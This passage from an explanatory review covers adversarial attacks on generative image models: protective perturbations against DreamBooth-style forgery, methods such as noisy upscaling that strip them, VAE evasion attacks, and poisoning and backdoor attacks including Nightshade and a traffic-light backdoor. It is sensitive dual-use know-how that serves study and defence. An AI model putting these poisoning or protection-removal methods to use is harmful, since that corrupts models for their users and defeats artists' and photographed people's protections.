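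They also varied the limit in a smaller test with 100 aeroplane photographs. Precision here is roughly the share of generated images that resemble the training images.

| Largest change per colour value | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.03 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.49 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.79 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.05 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.09 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.30 | 0.001 |

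At a limit of 2/255, the FID barely changes while precision falls by more than half, so an evaluator who used FID alone would miss the effect. The evaluation compares the generated images with the altered photographs that the imitator used, so at the larger limits some of the distance may come from the visible noise in those photographs.

More computing time also strengthened the perturbation, with diminishing returns. Ten rounds took 1.8 seconds per image and gave an FID of 122.9. Forty rounds took 6.3 seconds and gave 186.05, and 1,000 rounds took almost three minutes and gave 211.88.

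### Poisoning a model with altered pictures

Plain injection of bad samples, which Hui Sun and colleagues had found untried on generative models in 2021, is an inefficient way to lower quality, as a simple calculation shows. If a share $r$ of the training samples is bad, then

$$P_{train} = (1-r)\,P_{real} + r\,P_{bad}$$

A model that learned this mixture perfectly would produce bad samples at the rate $r$, and its other outputs would be as good as before. With a billion training images, an attacker would need about ten million bad ones to spoil one output in a hundred. Real networks don't learn perfectly, and carefully designed images may do disproportionate damage. Nightshade, for example, uses poisoned images to make a prompt for one thing produce another, though this redirects the output rather than lowering its quality.

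The attack is much easier in fine-tuning, where somebody adapts a finished model with a handful of pictures. If all the pictures come from one person's web page, that person controls the entire fine-tuning set and $r$ can be 1. Much of the later work on spoiled training data therefore concerns fine-tuning.

In *Anti-DreamBooth*, Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) studied this case for photographs of people. DreamBooth teaches a text-to-image model what a particular person looks like by fine-tuning it on a few photographs with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that comes to stand for that person. A second term in the loss trains the model to reproduce ordinary pictures of people, so that it does not forget what other people look like. Anyone with a few photographs of a person can then generate realistic fakes of them.

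To prevent this, the person adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each photograph $x_i$ before publishing it and keeps the original private. The best perturbations solve a nested problem:

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} A(\theta^*, X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{db}(\theta, x_i + \delta_i), \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \eta$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{db}$ is the DreamBooth loss, $X$ is the person's real photographs, $\eta$ is the limit on each perturbation, and $A$ measures how well the fine-tuned model can generate the person. In the inner problem, the forger fine-tunes the model as well as possible on the altered photographs to get the weights $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the person in the photographs tries to make those weights useless for generating them. Every change to a perturbation changes the weights the forger gets, so an exact solution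 would require repeating the whole fine-tuning after each adjustment. Earlier methods against face-editing GANs were simpler because they attacked one fixed generator that produced its output in a single pass.

Le and colleagues simplify both levels. Instead of $A$, they maximise the error that the model makes when it predicts the noise, as AdvDM does, and they attack individual denoising steps because the gradient of the whole process is out of reach. For the forger's model they use a surrogate, a stand-in that they train themselves. They tried two versions:

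- The first fine-tunes the surrogate once on clean photographs of the person and then keeps it fixed while the program computes the perturbations.
- The second alternates. It fine-tunes a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, uses the copy to improve the perturbations, and then fine-tunes the surrogate itself on the altered photographs before starting again.

The second version comes closer to the nested problem because the surrogate, like the forger's model, learns from the altered photographs.

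Le and colleagues tested the method on two sets of face photographs with several versions of Stable Diffusion. In the easiest setting, the protector knows which model, rare string and prompt the forger will use. This is plausible because only a few good models were openly available and many people keep the default settings. Under controlled conditions, the researchers report that their method broke every DreamBooth attempt and left prominent flaws in the images. They also found that it worked when the forger's model or prompt differed from the one they had assumed.

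Faisal and Jhuma (2025) report in *VagueGAN* that poisoned outputs can look better than clean ones. Their system adds a third network to a GAN to perturb the training input with a set probability, 0.3 in their example. This network is trained to make perturbations that are hard to notice and cause discriminator errors. After training, a program extracts the outlines from the GAN's output, and Stable Diffusion generates a detailed picture from the outlines and a text prompt.

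This design makes the comparison hard to interpret. The researchers used a single source image and judged the attack's success with their own measure. They extracted outlines with one method (Canny) for the clean pictures and another (Laplacian), which preserves finer detail, for the poisoned ones, so any improvement in the poisoned pictures could come from better outlines. Stable Diffusion also supplies most of the visible finish, so a flaw in the GAN's output might not appear in the final picture. The experiment shows that a poisoned system of this kind can still produce attractive pictures, but not that poisoning improves their quality.

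### Poor images or unrelated ones?

Le and colleagues count their defence as successful if the generated pictures are of very poor quality, show no recognisable person, or show the wrong person. Only the first condition describes a worse version of the intended output. A sharp portrait of a stranger protects the victim just as well, but it is an unrelated output of normal quality. The other protective methods mix the categories in similar ways.

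| Method | What the perturbation optimises | Reported effect | Result by the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Similarity to the latent representation of a grey image | The edit follows the prompt but has visible flaws | Lower quality in the wedding example |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Similarity of the final output to a grey image | The edit ignores the prompt | Unlike the intended output, or a chosen target if the match is close |
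| AdvDM against textual inversion | Error in predicting noise | The images fail to capture the object or style | Mostly unlike the intended output |
| AdvDM against image-to-image generation | Error in predicting noise | The images look unrealistic | Lower quality, if the subject remains recognisable |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Error in predicting noise after fine-tuning | Flawed faces, no clear person or the wrong person | Lower quality or unlike the intended output, case by case |

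PhotoGuard also shows that an attack's formula can differ from its purpose. Both versions steer towards a target, but the user only wants the edit to fail, whether or not the result is a grey picture. An evaluator who read only the formula would misclassify PhotoGuard as an attack with a chosen target.

Measuring quality and likeness separately can help sort the results. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) had people judge imitations of artists' work. They asked which of two images looked better and, separately, which came closer to the artist's style, regardless of flaws. The answers to the two questions followed very similar patterns across all the methods tested. For artistic style, then, quality and likeness tend to decline together, and many spoiled imitations probably meet parts of both criteria.

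### Protection for the owner, sabotage for the developer

People use these tools in order to spoil the output. *My Art My Choice* (2023) lists three complaints from artists: models produce derivatives of their work without liability, developers train on it without permission, and nobody pays them for outputs that replicate it. The paper offers its tool as a stopgap until the law catches up, and the tool lets artists choose how strong the protection should be. Liang and colleagues add that artists often lack the resources to sue and that declaring a ban on training does not enforce it. A person whose face appears in a harmful fake has an even more direct interest in making the model fail.

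A developer has reason to see the same perturbation as sabotage. It damages the output of a model that works correctly, and it affects legitimate users as well as forgers. An illustrator who wants to edit her own protected picture, or license it for training, needs the original. Developers who gather pictures from the web also have ordinary reasons to clean them. DiffPure, one of the programs that can remove protective perturbations, was first developed to defend classifiers against adversarial examples.

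Salman and colleagues propose that developers offer users and websites a service for immunising pictures against the developers' own models. When a developer trains a new model, it would build in the old perturbations as backdoors, so that pictures immunised years earlier would still resist editing. Salman and colleagues suggest that policymakers could encourage or compel developers to do this. The proposal addresses a real weakness of immunisation, since no perturbation transfers perfectly to every future model. But it does nothing about models from developers who refuse to take part, and participating developers would have to build a fault into their own models on purpose.

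### Removing the perturbation

A forger can process a protected picture before using it, to try to weaken the protection. The first developers of these tools tested some of these countermeasures. Liang and colleagues found that JPEG compression and a smoothing method had little effect on AdvDM, while enlarging the picture with a super-resolution network restored the FID better but did little for precision. Later that year, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, described existing perturbations as weak against simple noise removal and poor at transferring between imitation methods. Mist combines several loss terms to improve on both.

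Hönig and colleagues then tested Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and Glaze, a popular tool that alters a painting so that the model's encoder registers a different style. They gave the protections favourable conditions. The forger had only protected pictures to work with, and the researchers set each tool for maximum protection. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and generated images for ten prompts. Besides plain imitation, they tried four ways around the protection:

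- Adding a small amount of random noise to the picture before fine-tuning.
- Running the picture through DiffPure, which uses a second diffusion model, here Stable Diffusion XL, to remove the perturbation.
- Noisy upscaling, which adds random noise and then enlarges the picture with the Stable Diffusion Upscaler.
- IMPRESS++, a more complex method that requires access to the model's weights.

Noisy upscaling differs only slightly from a countermeasure that Glaze's developers had already considered. They compressed the picture as a JPEG before enlarging it, and the enlargement magnified the compression flaws. Noisy upscaling adds random noise to the picture instead of compressing it. The upscaler was trained on images with this kind of noise, so it removes the noise and the protective perturbation with it.

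Human judges compared the resulting imitations with imitations made from unprotected pictures. Hönig and colleagues conclude that a forger can easily bypass all three protections, and that the best imitations are indistinguishable in quality from those made from unprotected art. The successful methods used existing tools and, apart from IMPRESS++, needed no access to the weights. A forger might not need a countermeasure against Glaze, because its protection weakened considerably when the researchers replaced the fine-tuning program from Glaze's own evaluation with a standard one that differed in small details.

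The judges were paid online workers, who may notice less than an artist would. The researchers had hoped to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' limits. The researchers argue that laypeople are potential buyers of digital art, so an imitation that convinces them can already reduce an artist's sales. Glaze's developers had criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, for relying on automated scores and for performing poorly on contemporary artists. The new study addressed both criticisms by using human judgement and including contemporary artists.

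Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. Hönig and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that the artist has to act first. An artist chooses a perturbation when publishing a picture and can't change it in copies that people have already downloaded, while a forger can wait for a better removal tool or a new model. An update therefore protects only pictures published after it, or earlier ones that nobody has saved.

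This argument is strong against tools that promise lasting protection, but weaker against the more modest aim in the title of Salman and colleagues' paper, making misuse harder. They concede that cropping, rotating or filtering a picture may defeat their method, and that a determined forger could use Photoshop anyway. A perturbation might still stop someone who uploads a photograph to an editing program on impulse. How useful this is depends on how easily the perturbation can be removed, and adding noise to a picture and enlarging it takes little skill.

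*DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that earlier methods all add noise directly to the pixels, and that a larger perturbation survives JPEG compression better but leaves the protected picture visibly noisy. It instead adds the perturbation in the frequency domain, which describes a picture by its coarse and fine patterns and is also where JPEG compression works.

By 2026, protectors were also having trouble with the editing models themselves. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that earlier researchers focused on latent diffusion models with a known encoder, partly because attacking a complete diffusion model takes so much computing power. It reports that existing immunisation methods fail to protect pictures against some other editing models. Proprietary editors are particularly hard to protect against because the protector has only black-box access and may have to compute the perturbation on a substitute model.

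## How can an attacker redirect a model to another plausible output?

An attacker who wants a model to show something in particular must make the output convincing as well as wrong. This is harder than protecting a photograph with a perturbation, which only needs to make a forger's edit fail. The attacker's output might be a sharp portrait of the wrong person, which lies inside the data domain as Sun and colleagues define it, or a street scene in which a single traffic light has the wrong colour. Researchers have produced outputs like these by evasion on VAEs and by poisoning on several other kinds of model.

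### A picture that changes on its way to the receiver

Kos and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each image and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes back into an image. The attacker cannot change the code in transit but has a copy of the VAE. He puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender likes it and passes it on. The receiver's decoder then produces a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The sender saw a kitten and the receiver never sees the original, so neither has a reason to suspect anything.

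The sender and receiver may also be the same person, for example someone who compresses pictures for storage and opens them later. A surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it would have the same weakness. Kos and colleagues did not attack a working compression system, though other researchers had already proposed compression based on neural networks.

The attacker can only choose outputs that the decoder can produce. Kos and colleagues assume that the VAE already reconstructs images of the target class well, which also keeps the result inside the data domain. A VAE trained only on pictures of kittens could hardly display a payment request, so their example needs one trained on pictures of text as well. The target can also be the same kind of object as the original; for example, a forger might want the same digits in somebody else's handwriting.

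### Three objectives for the search

Kos and colleagues tried three attacks, all of which search for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda L(x, x^*) + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $L$ is the distance between the two. A larger $\lambda$ makes the alteration fainter. The attacks differ in the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the attacker still is from the goal:

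- The classifier attack adds a new classifier that reads the latent code and predicts a label. $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's error with respect to the label the attacker wants. This turns the problem into an attack on a classifier, for which many methods exist.
- The VAE-loss attack needs a target image $x_t$. It uses the loss function from the VAE's own training, but the reconstruction term now compares the reconstruction of $x^*$ with the reconstruction of $x_t$. The program has to encode and decode the image at every step.
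- The latent attack also needs a target image, but it compares only the codes, so that $\mathcal{L} = \|f_{enc}(x_t) - f_{enc}(x^*)\|$, where $f_{enc}$ is the encoder. It never runs the decoder during the search.

In the latent attack, the attacker can target the average code of several images instead of the code of one. An attacker who wants a thin, slanted zero but has no picture of one could average the codes of suitable zeros.

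The researchers ran the attacks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They show results for the VAE-GAN because it reconstructs images better than a plain VAE. The perturbation in the table is the average Euclidean distance between each original image and its altered version.

| Attack | Perturbation, digits | Seconds per 1,000 images, digits | Perturbation, house numbers | Seconds per 1,000 images, house numbers |
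|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On the digits, the latent attack was the fastest and changed the images least. The VAE-loss attack took about three times as long because of the decoding. Both worked well, and Kos and colleagues report that they had identical success rates with the same target images. The two tables agree to the last decimal for all 90 pairs of original and target digits. They consider this natural because the target is the same, but two searches with different objectives would not normally agree on every image, so the paper may contain the same results twice.

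On the house numbers, when the target was a zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros under the latent attack, compared with about 5 under the VAE-loss attack. However, the latent attack also used a 19% larger perturbation. Both attacks had the same $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ balances the perturbation against losses on different scales, so it did not restrict the two perturbations equally. The larger perturbation probably doesn't explain a gap this large, though a comparison at equal perturbation sizes would have settled the matter.

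Some of the attacks also succeed partly because the altered image itself resembles the target. Kos and colleagues print 12 examples of the latent attack on house numbers, and 11 of them come out as zeros. In two of these, the altered image already looks like a zero, and two more can be read as either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer looks at the light or the dark areas. A sender would notice the change in at least some of these images.

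On faces, however, the VAE-loss attack gave better matches than the latent attack, with a slightly smaller perturbation (8.98 against 9.78). This result does not fit Kos and colleagues' conclusion that the latent attack consistently gives the best results.

### Why fooling the classifier does not produce the right picture

The classifier attack looks almost perfect when judged only by the label. The added classifier correctly recognised 98.05% of ordinary digits from their latent codes. Under attack, its accuracy fell to zero for nine of the ten target digits and to about 2% for the tenth, and nearly all its wrong answers were the digit the attacker had chosen.

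The pictures were much less convincing. When success was measured by classifying the reconstruction, about 83% of fours became zeros when the attacker targeted zero, but only about 1% of zeros became eights when the attacker targeted eight. On the house numbers, the researchers found no value of $\lambda$ that made the classifier attack effective.

This happens because the objective doesn't include the decoder. Suppose the latent code is a single number, with the codes of real fours around −1 and those of real zeros around +1, and the classifier computes the probability of a zero as $1/(1+e^{-4z})$. This probability is 98% at +1, but it is already 92% at +0.6, where the decoder may draw a mixture of the two digits. It is more than 99.999% at +3, where no training image had a code and the decoder never learned what to draw. Since the probability keeps rising past +1, a search that tries to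 increase it can continue past the codes of real zeros.

Kos and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes assigned high confidence to codes far from the training data, which the decoder could not turn into plausible images. The latent attack avoids this problem because its loss reaches zero only at the code of the target image. If the target is a real image of the digit 0 and the search reaches its code, the decoder produces a 0.

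### Should the attacker aim at the output or the latent code?

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), however, found in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* that attacking the output only blurred the reconstruction. They attacked the latent code instead, which could turn the reconstruction into another digit. Kos and colleagues also attacked the latent code, but Tabacof and colleagues measured the difference between the codes of the adversarial and target images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because a VAE's encoder outputs a distribution.

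Kos and colleagues replied that the failed attempt sounded similar to their VAE-loss attack, which they had found very successful. They added that Tabacof and colleagues had not described their exact settings. The models also differed, as Tabacof and colleagues used plain VAEs, with 20 latent variables for the digits, and Kos and colleagues used a VAE-GAN with 50. Even so, the result of about 5 zeros in 100 on house numbers suggests that the output is sometimes a poor target.

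Tabacof and colleagues also doubted that an attacker could get a new picture from an almost invisible change. They ran the attack on 25 pairs of original and target images, using 100 settings for each pair that ranged from hardly penalising the perturbation to hardly allowing any. They had hoped to find a point at which the reconstruction suddenly switched to the target. Instead, perturbations as small as those typical of attacks on classifiers left the reconstruction practically unchanged. With larger perturbations, each gain in similarity to the target required a proportional increase in the perturbation, until the latent codes of the altered image and the target were practically the same and no further gain was possible.

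Classifiers do show such a switch, and Tabacof and colleagues traced it to the last step of the computation. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, which also changes in proportion to the perturbation, and then converts the scores into probabilities. As the score of the attacker's label rises steadily from 5 below the original label's score to 5 above it, its probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and almost half of this increase occurs in the middle fifth of the score range. An autoencoder outputs an image without this last step, so moving the output further toward the attacker's target takes a proportionally larger perturbation all the way.

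Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, attacked both the output and the latent code of several models and compared the results. For each pair of images, they ran the attack at 51 strengths and plotted the remaining distance to the target against the size of the perturbation, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1. The area under this curve measures the model's resistance to the attack. It is small if a slight perturbation brings the output close to the target, and close to 1 if the attack achieves almost nothing. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 pairs of images. DRAW is a VAE that builds up its image over several steps, here 16, using an attention mechanism to focus on one part at a time.

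| Model | Images | Attack on the latent code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | Digits | 27 | 35 |
| Simple VAE | House numbers | 19 | 19 |
| Simple VAE | Faces | 31 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | Digits | 35 | 56 |
| Convolutional VAE | House numbers | 18 | 19 |
| Convolutional VAE | Faces | 28 | 24 |
| DRAW | Digits | 91 | 69 |
| DRAW | House numbers | 96 | 34 |
| DRAW | Faces | 97 | 40 |

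These results suggest that the better method depends on the model and the images. On the two ordinary VAEs, the latent attack worked better on digits and the output attack worked slightly better on faces, as in Kos and colleagues' experiments. On DRAW, the latent attack had almost no effect and the output attack had some. The failure that Tabacof and colleagues described in 2016 did not recur, which suggests that it came from their settings and not from a general obstacle. The large gap that Kos and colleagues found on house numbers did not recur either. Kos and colleagues counted recognisable zeros, while Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measured how closely the output matched one particular image, which may explain part of the difference.

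In the new experiments, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found no attack that reproduced the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input, which confirmed the doubts about invisible changes. This makes the kitten example less plausible but still possible, because the sender has no clean version of the picture to compare with and may take the distortion for the grain of a bad photograph. The attacker only needs an image that people still recognise as a kitten, which is easier to make than one that looks unaltered.

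### Red lights that turn green

An attacker who can tamper with training can redirect a model without distorting its input. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack by Ding and colleagues on an image-cleaning model for driving. Such a model learns from pairs of pictures, one to be cleaned and one that the model should produce from it. Ding and colleagues put red traffic lights in the first picture of some pairs and green lights in the second. The model learned to clean pictures and to turn red lights green.

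This is a backdoor with an ordinary object as its trigger. The attacker doesn't need to be near the car, because there are already red lights on the road. As in the example of the missing pedestrians, the attacker wants the intended output with one detail changed. If the light fills 20 × 20 pixels of a 1,000 × 600 pixel picture, it covers less than 0.1% of the area, so the most important error in the picture would barely change the average difference over all pixels.

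Mohus and colleagues object that the attack requires precise control over paired examples and is impractical where clean and corrupted versions of an image are not both available. This rules out the attack for most models trained on unpaired images. The objection is weaker for image cleaning, where the developer needs pairs anyway and may get them from someone else. Ding and colleagues tested two defences. In fine-pruning, the developer removes some of the network's neurons and retrains it on clean data. The other defence clusters the network's internal activations, in the hope that the poisoned examples form their own cluster.

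### Nightshade: pictures of dogs that teach a model to draw cats

Text-to-image models train on so much data that it is hard to spoil their outputs in general. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noted that an attacker who targets one subject has to counter only the training images of that subject. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the dataset. Even "dog" appeared with only about 0.1%.

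Researchers first tested a crude attack, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They trained a model from scratch on a million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 images related to each concept. People judged the attack successful in 82% of outputs when the training data included 500 mislabelled pictures, and in 98% when it included 1,000. However, the attack needs many mislabelled pictures, and a program that compares captions with images can find most of them.

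Nightshade achieves the same effect with pictures that look correct. To make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs, the attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. From a collection of captioned dog pictures, the program finds the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to "dog" and picks some of them at random. Captions that concentrate on the dog affect the model's idea of a dog more strongly. The random choice makes it harder for a defender to repeat the selection.
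2. An openly available image model generates pictures from the prompt "a photo of a cat". They serve as anchors.
3. The program adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the dog picture $x_t$ that belongs to each caption, so that its features come to resemble those of an anchor $x^a$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|F(x_t+\delta) - F(x^a)\|_2^2 + \alpha \max(\|\delta\|_{LPIPS} - p,\ 0)$$

$F$ is the part of the image model that converts a picture into features. LPIPS measures how visible a change is, and the second term is zero when the change is within the budget $p$, which was 0.07. Processing each picture took 94 seconds on average on one graphics card.

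Nightshade perturbs an image of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat. A person still sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but a model trained on the image learns to connect the cat-like features with the word "dog". PhotoGuard's encoder attack uses the same kind of perturbation against a finished model, while Nightshade uses it to change the model's weights during training.

So few pictures are enough because of the choice of anchors. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary in pose, background and style, so training on them changes the weights in different directions, and these changes partly cancel out. The anchors are typical cats generated by the model itself, so they all change the weights in the same direction. When Shan and colleagues built the attack with the perturbations from Glaze instead, they needed about 800 pictures.

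The Nightshade paper tested its attack on 121 concepts, made up of 91 objects and 30 art styles. Besides a model trained from scratch, it used Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which were updated with 100,000 new captioned images plus the poisoned ones. The success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned images and above 84% with 200. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for 2026 systems.

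The success rate is the share of images that a classifier assigns to any concept other than the requested one. Like Kos and colleagues' rate that ignores the target, it does not show whether the model draws cats in particular. The printed examples do show the attacker's chosen concept once the number of poisoned pictures reaches about 100. With fewer, the attack often lowers the quality of the images without replacing their subject. Some outputs still count as dogs but are malformed, such as a dog with six legs. People rated only 40% of the "correct" outputs as usable after 25 poisoned pictures, and only 20% after 50.

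The number of poisoned pictures an attacker needs also depends on whether the developer trains a model from scratch or updates an existing one. In the model trained from scratch, the number needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of it. For an average concept this is about 45 pictures. LAION-Aesthetic contains roughly 624,000 images related to "dragon", so if the same proportion held for a model trained from scratch on the whole dataset, the attacker would need about 12,500. An update of 100,000 images is a much easier target. If 0.1% of them show dogs, 100 poisoned pictures are enough to match the number of clean ones. Shan and colleagues note that developers commonly update existing models instead of starting again, and that several versions of Stable Diffusion were made this way.

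The attack can still work when the attacker doesn't know which model the developer uses. When the researchers computed the perturbations on one model and trained another with 200 of the resulting pictures, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%. Later training on clean data weakened the effect slowly. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned with 500 pictures still failed in 84% of cases after training on another 200,000 clean images.

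### From one prompt to the whole model

A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat might try asking for a puppy. This rarely helps, because the damage spreads to concepts with similar meanings. Shan and colleagues measured similarity by the distance between two concepts in the space where the model represents text. The table gives the average success rates for Stable Diffusion XL.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
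|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The unpoisoned models also failed in up to 8% of cases, so the last row shows no measurable effect. However, an attack can also affect related concepts that are far from its target in the text space. After an attack on "fantasy art", for example, the model also failed on prompts for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist. The attack worked on longer prompts too, and its success rate stayed between 89% and 91% when users asked for a blue dog, a dog in the Amazon rainforest or a dog in the style of Van Gogh.

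Several attacks can coexist in one model. After the researchers redirected "dog" to cats and "fantasy art" to impressionism, a prompt with both terms produced a cat in an impressionist style. With many more attacks, the model began to fail on subjects they had not targeted. The researchers used 100 poisoned pictures per concept and measured the FID and how well the images matched their prompts (higher is better).

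| Model | Match with the prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, clean | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A model that outputs random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

At this point the outputs are no longer plausible alternatives. With 500 or more concepts poisoned, even prompts such as "a person" produced something close to random noise. Shan and colleagues suspect that the mismatched pictures disturb the part of the network that links words to regions of the image, but they leave finding the cause to later work. The amount of poison is also no longer small. Poisoning 250 concepts takes 25,000 pictures, one for every four clean images in the update, and 500 concepts take one for every two.

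The developer could try to remove the poisoned pictures before training. Shan and colleagues tested several filters on sets of 300 poisoned pictures per concept. One filter, which discards images on which a clean model has an unusually high training loss, removed 47% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones. The remaining 159 poisoned pictures were more than enough for the attack. Another filter, which checks whether caption and image agree, found 89% of the crudely mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's. This kind of filter mainly measures what a picture shows as a whole, while the image model's features also record fine detail, so a perturbation can change those features without changing the filter's result. Replacing all captions with automatic ones failed for the same reason, since the captioning program still described a dog. The researchers think a filter adapted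 to Nightshade might do better, but they did not build one.

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a tool for artists, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Unlike Glaze and Mist, which target fine-tuning, Nightshade is meant to make it costly for developers to collect pictures without permission, and the damage affects every user of the resulting model. Nightshade would still partly serve its purpose if developers could filter out the altered pictures, because they would no longer be training on them.

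### Changing which features occur together

Mohus and colleagues devised an attack in which every poisoned sample can be a genuine, correctly labelled photograph. The attacker changes only how often two features occur together. Take two features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and let $P_{ij}$ be the share of images in which the first has the value $i$ and the second the value $j$. The attack changes the four shares to

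$$P_{00}+\varepsilon, \quad P_{01}-\varepsilon, \quad P_{10}-\varepsilon, \quad P_{11}+\varepsilon$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the features occur together more often, and a negative one less often. The share of images with the first feature is $P_{10}+P_{11}$, and it stays the same because the changes to the two terms cancel out. The same holds for the second feature, so counting each feature separately gives the expected numbers.

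In CelebA, 45% of the faces have the label "high cheekbones" and 42% have the label "male". The joint shares and the largest possible change are as follows:

| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither label | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Male only | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| High cheekbones only | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Both labels | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The attacker replaces photographs from the two middle rows with others from the first and last rows. This raises the correlation between the two labels from about −0.24 to 0.94, but 45% of the faces still have high cheekbones and 42% are still male.

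The researchers trained two kinds of generator on such data, Diffusion StyleGAN and a diffusion model called DDPM-IP. For each setting, they trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data, then used classifiers to find the features in the generated images. The table gives the average correlations.

| Features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
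| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs (pictures of recipes) | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda (pictures of recipes) | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes are statistically significant, although the one for olive oil and eggs is very small. The generators reproduced only part of the correlation in the data, and the diffusion model reproduced less of it than the GAN. Attacks on the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture gave mixed results, and for the GAN only one of six was significant at the 5% level.

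The attacker needs no access to the training program but must supply a lot of data. In the cheekbones example, the attacker replaces 70,170 photographs, or 58% of the dataset. Mohus and colleagues found that the correlation in the generated faces rose steadily with the share of data the attacker controlled, and was significantly higher than in clean models once that share exceeded 10%. Few attackers could replace a tenth of a dataset gathered from the whole web, so the more realistic danger comes from someone who publishes a whole dataset or contributes heavily to a small one. Mohus and colleagues are mainly concerned about synthetic data used to train other models, for example in medical imaging. A diagnostic model trained on such data could learn a connection between two features that exists only because an attacker put it there.

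They describe the attack as stealthy because neither the frequency of the features nor the FID changed noticeably. The FID result is weaker than it sounds, because they compared each generator with its own training data, arguing that a victim would have only the poisoned dataset. This comparison measures whether the generator has learned its data, so a perfect copy of the poisoned data would score zero. A comparison with clean data could reveal the change, since FID also uses the covariance of the features. If the two labels in the cheekbone example were the only features, each with a variance of 1, the poisoned data would have an FID of about 1.03 relative to the clean data.

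### Why a single output reveals so little

These attacks produce ordinary pictures, so an observer can recognise the fault only by comparing the picture with something else, which varies by attack.

| Attack | What the observer sees | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kos and colleagues' latent attack | A normal digit or face | The picture that the sender chose |
| Ding and colleagues' traffic lights | A clear street scene with a green light | The original camera picture |
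| Nightshade | A normal cat | The prompt |
| Associative poisoning | A normal face | Many outputs, and the correct correlation |

Nightshade is the easiest to notice, because the user wrote the prompt and can see that the picture doesn't match. In the other two attacks on individual outputs, whoever relies on the output usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. The receiver uses compression to avoid getting the whole picture, and a driving system uses the cleaned camera picture so that it doesn't have to look at the original for every decision.

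Associative poisoning does not make any individual picture faulty. Suppose a generator reproduced the data in the cheekbone example exactly, and an observer sees one output, a man with high cheekbones. Such faces make up 13% of the clean outputs and 42% of the poisoned ones, so a poisoned model is about three times as likely to produce one. An observer who initially put the chance of poisoning at 1% should raise it to about 3%, which is too low to justify withdrawing the model.

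A defender can learn much more from a collection of outputs. For Diffusion StyleGAN, the correlation between the two labels averaged −0.135 in the clean models and 0.440 in the poisoned ones. An estimate from 100 images is typically off by about 0.1, so 100 faces would be enough to tell these averages apart if the defender knew which pair of labels to examine and what the correct correlation was.

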